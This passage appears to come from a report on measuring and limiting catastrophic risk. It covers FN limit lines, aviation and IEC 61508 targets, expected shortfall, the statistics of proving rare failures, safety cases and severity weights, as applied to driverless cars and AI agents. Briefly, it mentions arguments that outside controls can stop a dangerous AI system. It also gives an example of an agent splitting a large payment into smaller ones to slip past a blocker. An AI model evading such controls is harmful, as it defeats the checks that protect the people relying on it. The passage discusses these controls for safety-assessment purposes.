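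| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

The steeper line is stricter about the largest accidents and more lenient about small ones. "Risk averse" here refers to this difference in strictness, and does not mean that the system as a whole must be safer.

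Aviation's best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems, which gave a target of one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each way of failing, and the limit for the whole aircraft is 100 times higher.

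IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes an example table that works like a stepped Farmer line. In the table, an event that kills several people is unacceptable in any circumstances if it happens more than once in 100,000 years. The threshold is once in 10,000 years for a single death and once in 1,000 years for major injuries. The standard then uses four safety integrity levels to grade the systems that protect against such events, such as those that shut down a plant.

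| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

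A limit's unit of exposure matters as much as its number. A system at the lower edge of level 3 fails dangerously about once in 1,140 years of constant use, but if 10,000 copies run at once, one of them will do so about every six weeks. Limits per hour or per mile let the number of disasters grow with the amount of work, while HSE's annual limit covers a whole site, however busy it is. In the late 1970s G. H. Kinchin, also of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, started from a total. He suggested that all of Britain's reactors together should pose about as much risk as meteorites, and gave each of an assumed 100 reactors one-hundredth of that. AI systems also need a limit that starts from the total, because a company can copy a program much faster than anyone can build reactors.

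### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers express limits on large losses in money, using two standard measures. Value at risk at 99.99% is the smallest amount that the loss does not exceed in at least 99.99% of cases. Expected shortfall at 99.99% is the average loss in the worst 0.01% of cases. On an exceedance curve, value at risk is the loss at which the curve drops to a chosen frequency, whereas a Farmer-type limit sets a maximum frequency for a chosen size of loss.

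The payments example from the first section shows how far apart the two can be. The person loses $2,000 in 2% of decisions, so every one of the worst 0.01% costs $2,000, and both measures equal $2,000. The AI system makes a $20 million error in 0.0005% of decisions. The other 0.0095% needed to fill up the worst 0.01% are errors that cost $1,000 each. Its value at risk is therefore $1,000, and its expected shortfall is

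(0.000005 × $20,000,000 + 0.000095 × $1,000) / 0.0001 = $1,000,950

| Worker | Average loss per decision | Value at risk, 99.99% | Expected shortfall, 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $40 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| AI system, worst error $20 million | $105 | $1,000 | about $1 million |
| AI system, worst error $7 million | $40 | $1,000 | about $351,000 |

The AI system is the safer worker by value at risk, and would be even if its worst error cost $20 billion, because the measure ignores the size of any loss beyond the cutoff. The AI system's expected shortfall is about 500 times the person's. Expected shortfall also distinguishes the person from the AI system in the last row, even though the two have the same average.

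In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a sound measure of risk should have. If one activity loses at least as much as another in every case, its measured risk must be at least as high. Adding a certain loss must raise the risk by that amount, and doubling every loss must double the risk. The risk of two activities combined must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

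Value at risk can violate the last property. For example, if the first AI system makes 21 independent decisions, each has a value at risk of $1,000, which adds up to $21,000. But the chance of at least one $20 million error among the 21 is just over 1 in 10,000, so the value at risk of the batch is about $20 million. A manager who checked only the value at risk of each decision would miss nearly all the danger. Expected shortfall has all four properties, so the expected shortfall of the batch can't exceed the sum of the separate figures, which is about $21 million.

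Estimates of expected shortfall are still only as reliable as the data. In a trial of 20,000 decisions, the worst 0.01% is two decisions. In nine out of ten such trials, both would cost $1,000, which would make the AI system look safer than the person. Expected shortfall also requires a finite mean, which is why Ahmad and Dobson rejected it for blackouts.

### Losses that end the activity

When we judge by average losses, we assume that later gains can make up for a loss. This fails if the loss ends the activity, because then there are no later gains. The firm with $5 million in reserves would be ruined by the AI system's worst error, which costs $7 million, even though the system's average loss is $40 per decision, the same as the person's. The firm's chance of getting through n decisions without that error is (1 − 0.000005)^n, or about 61% for 100,000 decisions and 0.7% for a million. The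 average describes losses across a large group of such firms, or for one rich enough to keep paying, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to this firm.

The firm can use the same formula to set a ceiling on the rate of ruinous errors. For a 99% chance of surviving a million decisions, it needs the ruinous error to occur no more than about once in 100 million decisions, which is 500 times less often than it does now. A longer horizon requires a lower ceiling, and no ceiling above zero keeps the firm safe forever.

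Something like this has happened in driving. Uber and Cruise each ended their driverless program after a single crash, and one of those crashes wasn't fatal. The RAND model of lives saved adds up road deaths year by year and doesn't include the possibility that one crash ends a program.

A defender of averages can answer that the lost future is another cost and belongs in the sum. If bankruptcy would also destroy $10 million of future profits, the ruinous error costs $17 million, and the AI system's average rises to about $90 per decision. The firm would then choose the person even without a ceiling. This is a good answer when someone can put a figure on the lost future and the decision-maker bears the whole loss.

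Often neither is true. A firm with few future profits to protect can lose only its $5 million, so the AI system costs it about $30 per decision, compared with $40 for the person. Creditors or victims bear the remaining $2 million of each ruinous error. An outside regulator therefore has a reason to impose a ceiling that the firm would not choose. But the argument from ruin applies only at the level where the ruin occurs. If a crash destroys a taxi company, road transport continues, and society can still benefit from the company's competitors.

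### A formal definition of catastrophe

Most ceilings require someone to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. HSE uses 50 deaths but could have chosen 20 or 200. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition meant for powerful AI systems whose goals differ from what people want.

They start from two reference points. The first, the baseline value, is how well things would go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the AI system, including whatever people would achieve by themselves. Anything below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also makes the world slightly worse. The second, the orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution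 over events that the shortest possible computer program can describe.

Their example is the building game Minecraft. A player spends a long time building a city, and the baseline is the city as it continues to grow. If the contents of every cell in the game world were instead chosen at random, the world would contain almost no buildings or parks that anyone wanted. The drop from the baseline to this random world is the loss of everything the player has built. Marklund and colleagues prefer the random world as a yardstick to the worst possible outcome, a world deliberately filled with what the player hates most, which would be far worse. They choose it because the usual worry about AI is indifference to human goals rather than malice.

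Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

With η = 0.5, a system is catastrophic if its performance falls at least halfway from the baseline to the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a small grid world. The baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less would be catastrophic.

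V is an expected value, so this definition covers only catastrophic averages. Suppose an AI system in the grid world raises the value to 9 in 99 deployments out of 100 and reduces it to 0 in the other one. Its expected value is 8.91, which is above the baseline, so the definition does not count the system as catastrophic to any degree. An assessor could set a ceiling of Farmer's kind by applying the same threshold to each outcome separately and limiting the probability of falling below it. The baseline would also suit a comparison with human workers, since it is what happens if people carry on without the AI system.

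### When the ceiling rejects the safer option

A ceiling on catastrophes can rule out the option that kills fewer people. At face value, Waymo's record implies about 2.3 fewer fatal crashes a year than human drivers would have over the same distance. Suppose the fleet also had a hidden fault that would kill 100 people once in 200 years, or an average of 0.5 a year. Counting one death per ordinary crash, the fleet would still save about 1.8 lives a year. But HSE's line, extended to 100 deaths, allows such an accident only once in 10,000 years, so the fleet would exceed it by a factor of 50. A regulator who applied the line would return the driving to people, and more people would die. HSE did not design its figure for road traffic, but any ceiling low enough to matter can have this effect.

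HSE accepts the consequence in principle. It regards a risk in its top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it or someone can modify the activity to reduce the risk. The second exception is the best reply to the Waymo example, because the company usually has other options besides running the fleet as it stands or withdrawing it. A firm ceiling gives the company a strong reason to look for the fault, or to stagger software updates so that one fault cannot reach every car. The ceiling leads to few extra deaths if a fix is quick and cheap, but about 18 if the fix takes ten years.

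Evans and Verlander (1997) made a more technical case against limit lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They objected that using the lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, and recommended minimizing average harm instead. HSE's line shows the first problem. A plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years, although that averages 0.0125 deaths a year. A plant that can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and whose curve runs exactly along the line, passes with about 0.075 deaths a year, six times as many. This happens because the result depends only on the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

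Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two systems. One kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each just meets a limit that allows accidents killing n or more people 1/n times a year. If a regulator assesses the two together and doubles the limit to match, the pair should again just meet the limit, but it reaches only 55% of the permitted frequency. If the regulator keeps the original limit, the pair exceeds it by 10%. The result depends on whether the regulator counts them as one system or two, although the danger is the same.

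HSE partly addresses this by setting the boundary in advance. It treats everything under one company's control at one location, or a whole pipeline or railway line, as a single unit. AI systems have no such natural boundary. The unit could be one car, one company's fleet, or every product that uses the same underlying model, and a system could meet the limit at one level but exceed it at the next.

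HSE came to rely less on the ceiling. In its guidance for inspectors, it noted that researchers had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents, and it told inspectors to base their judgments on average deaths per year. It also said it would not force companies to reduce a risk that was a concern only because many people might die at once. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the one-in-5,000 figure.

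It did keep a milder form of the idea. British companies must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and according to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, that judgment should consider whether many people could be killed at once. The guidance for inspectors mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a company close to the limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million per death prevented. This approach makes companies spend more to reduce catastrophic risk but doesn't forbid the risk, so it avoids the all-or-nothing verdicts that Evans and Verlander criticized.

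### Whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths

A line steeper than −1 needs further justification, because it gives a death in a large accident more weight than a death in a small one. TU Delft compares an explosion that kills 1,000 people with 1,000 road crashes that kill one person each. The victims and their families lose as much in either case. Money spent preventing the explosion can't also be spent preventing the crashes, so a society that pays extra to avoid mass accidents will have more deaths overall.

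One reply is that disasters cause harm beyond the deaths themselves. Hospitals and emergency services can plan for a steady flow of casualties, but a sudden disaster may overwhelm them, and a town that loses a tenth of its people at once may not recover. A disaster can also turn the public against a useful technology, as Kalra warned about driverless cars. These harms are real, but an assessor can estimate them and add them to the average, as with the lost profits of a bankrupt firm. They do not obviously grow with the number of deaths in the way that a slope of −2 implies.

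Public reaction is a poor guide to the right slope. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The government then required companies that run such activities to be licensed, a control it normally kept for things like explosives and nuclear plants, even though the historical risk of death was low. HSE attributes the decision to the high standard of care that society expects from those who look after young people. That concern is legitimate, but a curve of frequency against number of deaths cannot represent it.

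Another reason for caution about large accidents, regardless of how much each death counts, is that their risk is hard to verify. In 1975 Bowen, a British risk analyst, pointed out that after a major disaster it would be hard to tell whether the operator had been unlucky or had relied on an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk. He opposed stricter frequency limits for disasters because operators might be unable to show that they had met them. Instead, he proposed keeping the same limit and requiring much greater confidence that the plant was within it. That confidence is difficult to establish for an event that may never have happened.

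## The case that counting cannot show catastrophes are rare enough

A limit on catastrophes is useful only if someone can check whether a system stays within it. For the rarest and worst failures, checking by running the system and counting its catastrophes can take more testing than anyone can do before the system goes into use. Some engineers and statisticians would therefore rely on a reasoned safety argument instead.

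### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system completes n tasks without failing. If it fails on a share p of tasks, and the outcome of one task does not affect another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, an evaluator rules out every rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains solves

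(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when a test finds no failures. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks takes 3 million tasks without a failure.

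| Target | Clean exposure needed for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per million agent tasks | 3 million tasks | 3 weeks for 1,000 copies, at 10 minutes a task |
| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 342,000 years for one unit |

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) bases the road figure on the US death rate in 2013 and assumes that the cars drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the 2024 rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 250 million miles. Fleets have also grown, and Waymo's cars, at 4 million miles a week, cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

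But each failure raises the requirement. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with three it becomes 7.8. Waymo has had three fatal collisions, so it would need about 350 million miles in total, with no further fatal crashes, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human rate of about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles. It had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026.

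Counting is thus becoming feasible for ordinary fatal crashes, but not for the hypothetical failure that kills 100 people once in 9 billion miles. Ruling out that failure would take 27 billion miles without it, or about 130 years at the present annual mileage.

### Showing that one rate is lower than another

Even good systems often fail a test that allows no failures. A car that is 20% safer than the human average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would cause 2.4 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it has only a 9% chance of passing, compared with 5% for a car no safer than people. The test therefore barely distinguishes between the two, and even a car ten times safer than people would fail it about a quarter of the time.

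To detect a modest improvement, an evaluator has to wait until enough deaths have occurred to compare with the human figure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the self-driving cars about 99. Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, which is about 10 here, so a gap of 25 deaths is unlikely to be due to chance.

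Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more driving. The expected gap grows in proportion to distance, but chance variation grows only with the square root of distance, so detecting an improvement a quarter as large requires at least 16 times the distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles.

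These calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, but it changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and had risen again by 2024. If it takes ten years to test a car against the human rate, that rate may be different by the end.

### Why an update weakens the record

The rule of three applies to a system that stays the same, but developers update software constantly. A repair may remove one fault but introduce another, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody can be confident that a repaired program is even as reliable as before unless they are confident that the repair added no new fault. They thought the only way to gain that confidence was to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

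If a version of Waymo's software covers 16 million miles in a month without a death, the rule of three shows only that it causes fewer than 19 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 16 times the US average. The previous version's record is still some evidence if the change is small and engineers understand its effects. But applying that record to the new version depends on their analysis of the change, which the mileage cannot confirm.

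AI agents have more parts that can change. Pan and colleagues point out that test results may stop being valid when a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches. A company can therefore lose part of its evidence even if the model stays the same.

### The two papers of 1993

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over control of aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

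Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as testers remove its bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

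The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours, and because there are three pairs, the vote fails about once in 3.3 billion hours. If the teams made some of the same mistakes, joint failures might occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would then have about a 92% chance of ending without a joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

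Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by showing that testing brings diminishing returns. In data from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early. Those that remain take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large programs, a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

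They also calculated that, for someone with no other information, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a one-half chance of surviving another t hours. An engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. A target this strict can be reasonable, because if a critical aircraft system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

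Littlewood and Strigini argued that even if engineers built sufficiently reliable critical software, they would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. They did not conclude that such software was unsafe, but one remedy was to avoid depending on it. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow the assumption that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a figure that 30,000 test demands without a failure can support. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection.

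### Where the argument is weaker

The infeasibility argument applies best to systems that run continuously and cannot run faster in a test. Butler and Finelli acknowledged an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. Many AI tasks resemble this case. A company can run millions of trial payments on many machines at once, and nobody loses money when one goes wrong.

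In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They thought the main doubts would then be about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. If that program catches only half of all failures, 3 million tasks with no detected failures support an upper limit of one failure in 500,000 tasks, rather than one in a million. They also rejected the claim, often attributed to them, that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

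Reliability requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while a later reactor design called for no more than once in a billion. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level, but it also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

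### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before it runs. Engineers may have inspected its design or used its parts elsewhere. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses this knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and hardly anyone can justify a complete set of them.

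Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. The method then finds the set of starting probabilities that gives the least favorable answer while still fitting this statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driverless cars.

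Suppose the design goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it, and wants to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people. In the least favorable case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is only slightly worse than people, where the problem is hardest to detect. The odds in the car's favor start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. If h is the human rate and g the goal, n clean miles multiply the odds by e^(n(h − g)), so

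9 × e^(n(h − g)) = 19

n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that the rule of three demands. The saving depends almost entirely on the starting confidence.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than people | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
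| 95% | none |

A starting confidence of 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and an assessor has no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes, which here would mean eight earlier cars, each shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers. No driverless car has yet driven far enough to show that. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check it by conventional methods.

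A single death raises the same method's requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, if the assessor accepts that the car's true rate might be as low as one death per million billion miles. In the least favorable case, a car that met its goal would be so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car did not meet it. The rule of three, adjusted for one failure, would require only 435 million miles.

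Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favorable starting probabilities change with the question, so an assumption that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence between trials can have a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

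### Arguing from hazards and mechanisms

If most of the confidence in a system has to come from knowledge of how it works, that knowledge needs as much scrutiny as the test results. A safety case is a way to present it for reviewers to check. The developer starts with a claim, such as that an AI agent is safe enough to make payments for a company. The developer then lists the hazards that could make the claim false, explains what prevents each of them or limits the damage, and gives evidence that these measures work. The developer also states what the company will monitor once the agent is in use, and under what conditions the company will withdraw it.

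Breaking the problem down this way can greatly reduce testing. Suppose the company wants to show that the agent makes a ruinous payment no more than once in a billion decisions. Counting alone would take 3 billion clean decisions. Suppose also that a separate program blocks any payment above $10,000 that two people have not approved. If the agent attempts no ruinous payment in 300,000 trial decisions, its rate of attempts is probably below one in 100,000. If the program stops all of 30,000 oversized test payments, it probably misses fewer than one in 10,000. Multiplying these two limits gives one in a billion, from 330,000 trials.

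The multiplication is valid only if the blocker works as well on the agent's real mistakes as on the test payments. Butler and Finelli criticized the same assumption of independence in voting programs. An agent that split a $20 million payment into 2,000 payments of $10,000 would get past the blocker every time. A safety case still relies on the assumption but puts it in writing, so a reviewer can think of the split payment and ask for a limit on daily totals.

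Waymo's safety case follows this pattern. The company breaks down the possible hazards of its cars and sets criteria for accepting each new version, then uses crash statistics afterwards to check whether the process worked. For AI systems in general, Pan and colleagues recommend a "reliability case" that states what the system is for, the conditions in which it may operate, what counts as a failure, and which changes require fresh evidence.

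### Why beating the human average may not be enough

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, has made the fullest argument against accepting driverless cars just because their average safety record is better than that of human drivers. He makes it in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in later papers with the law professor William Widen. Part of the argument is statistical. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* reports his rough estimate that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to go 600 million miles without a death to show that they match those drivers.

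Koopman's other objections would stand even if everyone knew the average exactly. The total harm can fall while some of it shifts from one group to another. For example, a fleet might reduce deaths among people in cars from 80 to 30 a year but raise deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 40. The total falls from 100 to 70, but the risk to pedestrians doubles, and many of them never chose to use the service. Koopman considers this unacceptable, especially when the added risk falls on people already vulnerable.

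Waymo's figures show no shift of risk from one broad group to another. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. Injury crashes were also 65% to 90% lower in all five areas. But the published totals cannot rule out a higher risk for a smaller group, such as wheelchair users or young children.

Koopman also argues that a company should be held responsible when its computer does something that would be negligent in a person. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone is not excused by 30 years without a crash, and Koopman sees no reason to give a computer more leeway. In Uber's fatal 2018 crash, for example, the car's software classified a woman pushing a bicycle first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and its automatic braking was off. A good average safety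 record in the rest of the fleet would not have made that setup reasonable.

People who judge by average harm can object that a ban on every negligent act might keep a life-saving fleet off the road. That is a serious objection if the only choice is between the fleet as it stands and no fleet, but usually the company can also correct the behavior or suspend service where the problem occurs. The ban then works like a limit on catastrophes, because the company must fix a known fault instead of offsetting it against lives saved elsewhere.

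### What standards and developers require

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case the main basis for approval. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists the topics a case must address but sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. It calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the case still hold once the product is in use.

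The UN regulation on automated driving combines several kinds of evidence, none of which is meant to establish alone that a vehicle is safe. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case, and use track and road tests. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report problems. For example, a track test can show that a car handles a known danger, while monitoring may reveal a danger that nobody had identified.

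Developers of general-purpose AI have borrowed the idea, although their hazards are less familiar. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for reviewing a safety case before externally launching a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer could make in such a case: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

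A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe by testing whether it can perform the necessary steps, which avoids the need to count catastrophes. But this argument stops working as models become more capable, and the other three arguments depend on controls or dispositions that are harder to verify. The developer also usually writes the safety case and has a strong commercial interest in its conclusion.

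### When a safety case is wrong

The worst known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, but had missed the danger.

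Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful analysis would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the case treated the analysis as a formality because of that record, which could not rule out a rare fire.

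Nobody has good figures on how often safety cases fail, and one bad example cannot supply them. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still had little hard evidence that recommended practices lead to reliable software. They were astonished that users of the IEC 61508 safety standard could not agree on how reliable a system built to it would be. Nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. It is therefore unknown how much uncertainty such practices add to a safety case that relies on them.

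Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers rather than reassurance. Monitoring the assumptions also helps, because they can fail much more often than catastrophes occur. The payments case assumed the agent attempts a ruinous payment less than once in 100,000 decisions. If the blocker's log shows ten attempts in the first 100,000, the company learns its argument is wrong while the blocker is still stopping the payments.

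## How errors are weighted by severity

Whether an assessor counts failures or reviews a safety case, the record of what went wrong will mix trivial errors with serious ones. A severity-weighted error rate turns such a record into a single number, with each error counting in proportion to a weight for its severity:

severity-weighted error rate = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ) / exposure

Here n₁ is the number of errors at the lowest severity level and w₁ is the weight of each one, and so on up to the highest level, k. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate. If each weight is the monetary cost of an error at that level, it gives the average loss per unit of exposure. Most evaluations of AI systems use weights between these two, and the choice of weights can change which worker looks safer.

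### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two AI systems each perform 10,000 tasks. System A makes 100 minor errors. System B makes 20 minor errors and one grave error.

| Weight of a minor error | Weight of a grave error | System A's total | System B's total | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 25 | 6 | B |
| 1 | 24 | 100 | 44 | B |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 | tie |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,020 | A |

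Only the ratio between the two weights affects the ranking. System B makes 80 fewer minor errors and one more grave error, so it is safer if a grave error is less than 80 times as bad as a minor one. In general,

break-even ratio = difference in minor errors / difference in grave errors

An assessor therefore only needs to judge whether the weight of a grave error is above or below 80. This is easy if the minor error is a misspelled name and the grave one is a deleted customer database.

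The ratio also determines how much luck affects the result. A system that makes one grave error in 10,000 tasks could have a long-run average from 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000, at 95% confidence. With weights of 1 and 1,000, System B's true total could therefore be as low as 45 or as high as 5,600. System A made no grave errors, but by the rule of three its average could be as high as 3 per 10,000, which would raise its total to 3,100. The ranking then depends on one event that could easily have happened to either system. With weights of 0.25 and 1, the same event raises System B's total only from 5 to 6, and the ranking is secure. Small ratios give stable rankings because grave errors barely affect the totals, and weighting those errors heavily requires far more data.

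### Where weights come from

Some assessors measure severity in money. Road agencies put a cost on crashes at each injury level, and Wheatley and colleagues counted each death in a nuclear accident as $6 million. A monetary scale has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,000 people can count 1,000 times as much as one that kills a single person. But many harms, such as a breach of privacy, have no agreed price.

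Medicine relies more on expert scales. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes two kinds. Scales from the World Health Organization (WHO) and a US health agency grade what happened to the patient, from no harm to death. When the outcome is unknown, Dean and Barber's scale for medication errors grades what could have happened. Tests of AI advice usually need the second kind, because no patient follows the advice. The WHO version used in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) defines "severe" harm strictly, requiring both a life-saving or other major intervention and a shortened life or major lasting damage.

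These scales rank harms but don't measure how much worse one grade is than the next, so evaluators have to assign the weights. They often do this by judgment and state the weights as policy. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests AI systems that match cancer patients with drugs, computes a safety score from 0 to 100. It gives a weight of 0.30 to endorsing a therapy that the evidence doesn't support, and 0.20 to each of two measures of how well the system handles uncertain cases. A system that endorsed every unsupported therapy would lose only 30 points for doing so.

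*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) weights a robot's detour at 1, a near miss at 5 and a collision at 25, and calls these weights a reasonable engineering judgment. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) gives false medical information a weight of 0.25 and privacy harm 0.10. It recommends a formal survey of clinicians and ethicists to check such weights before anyone relies on them.

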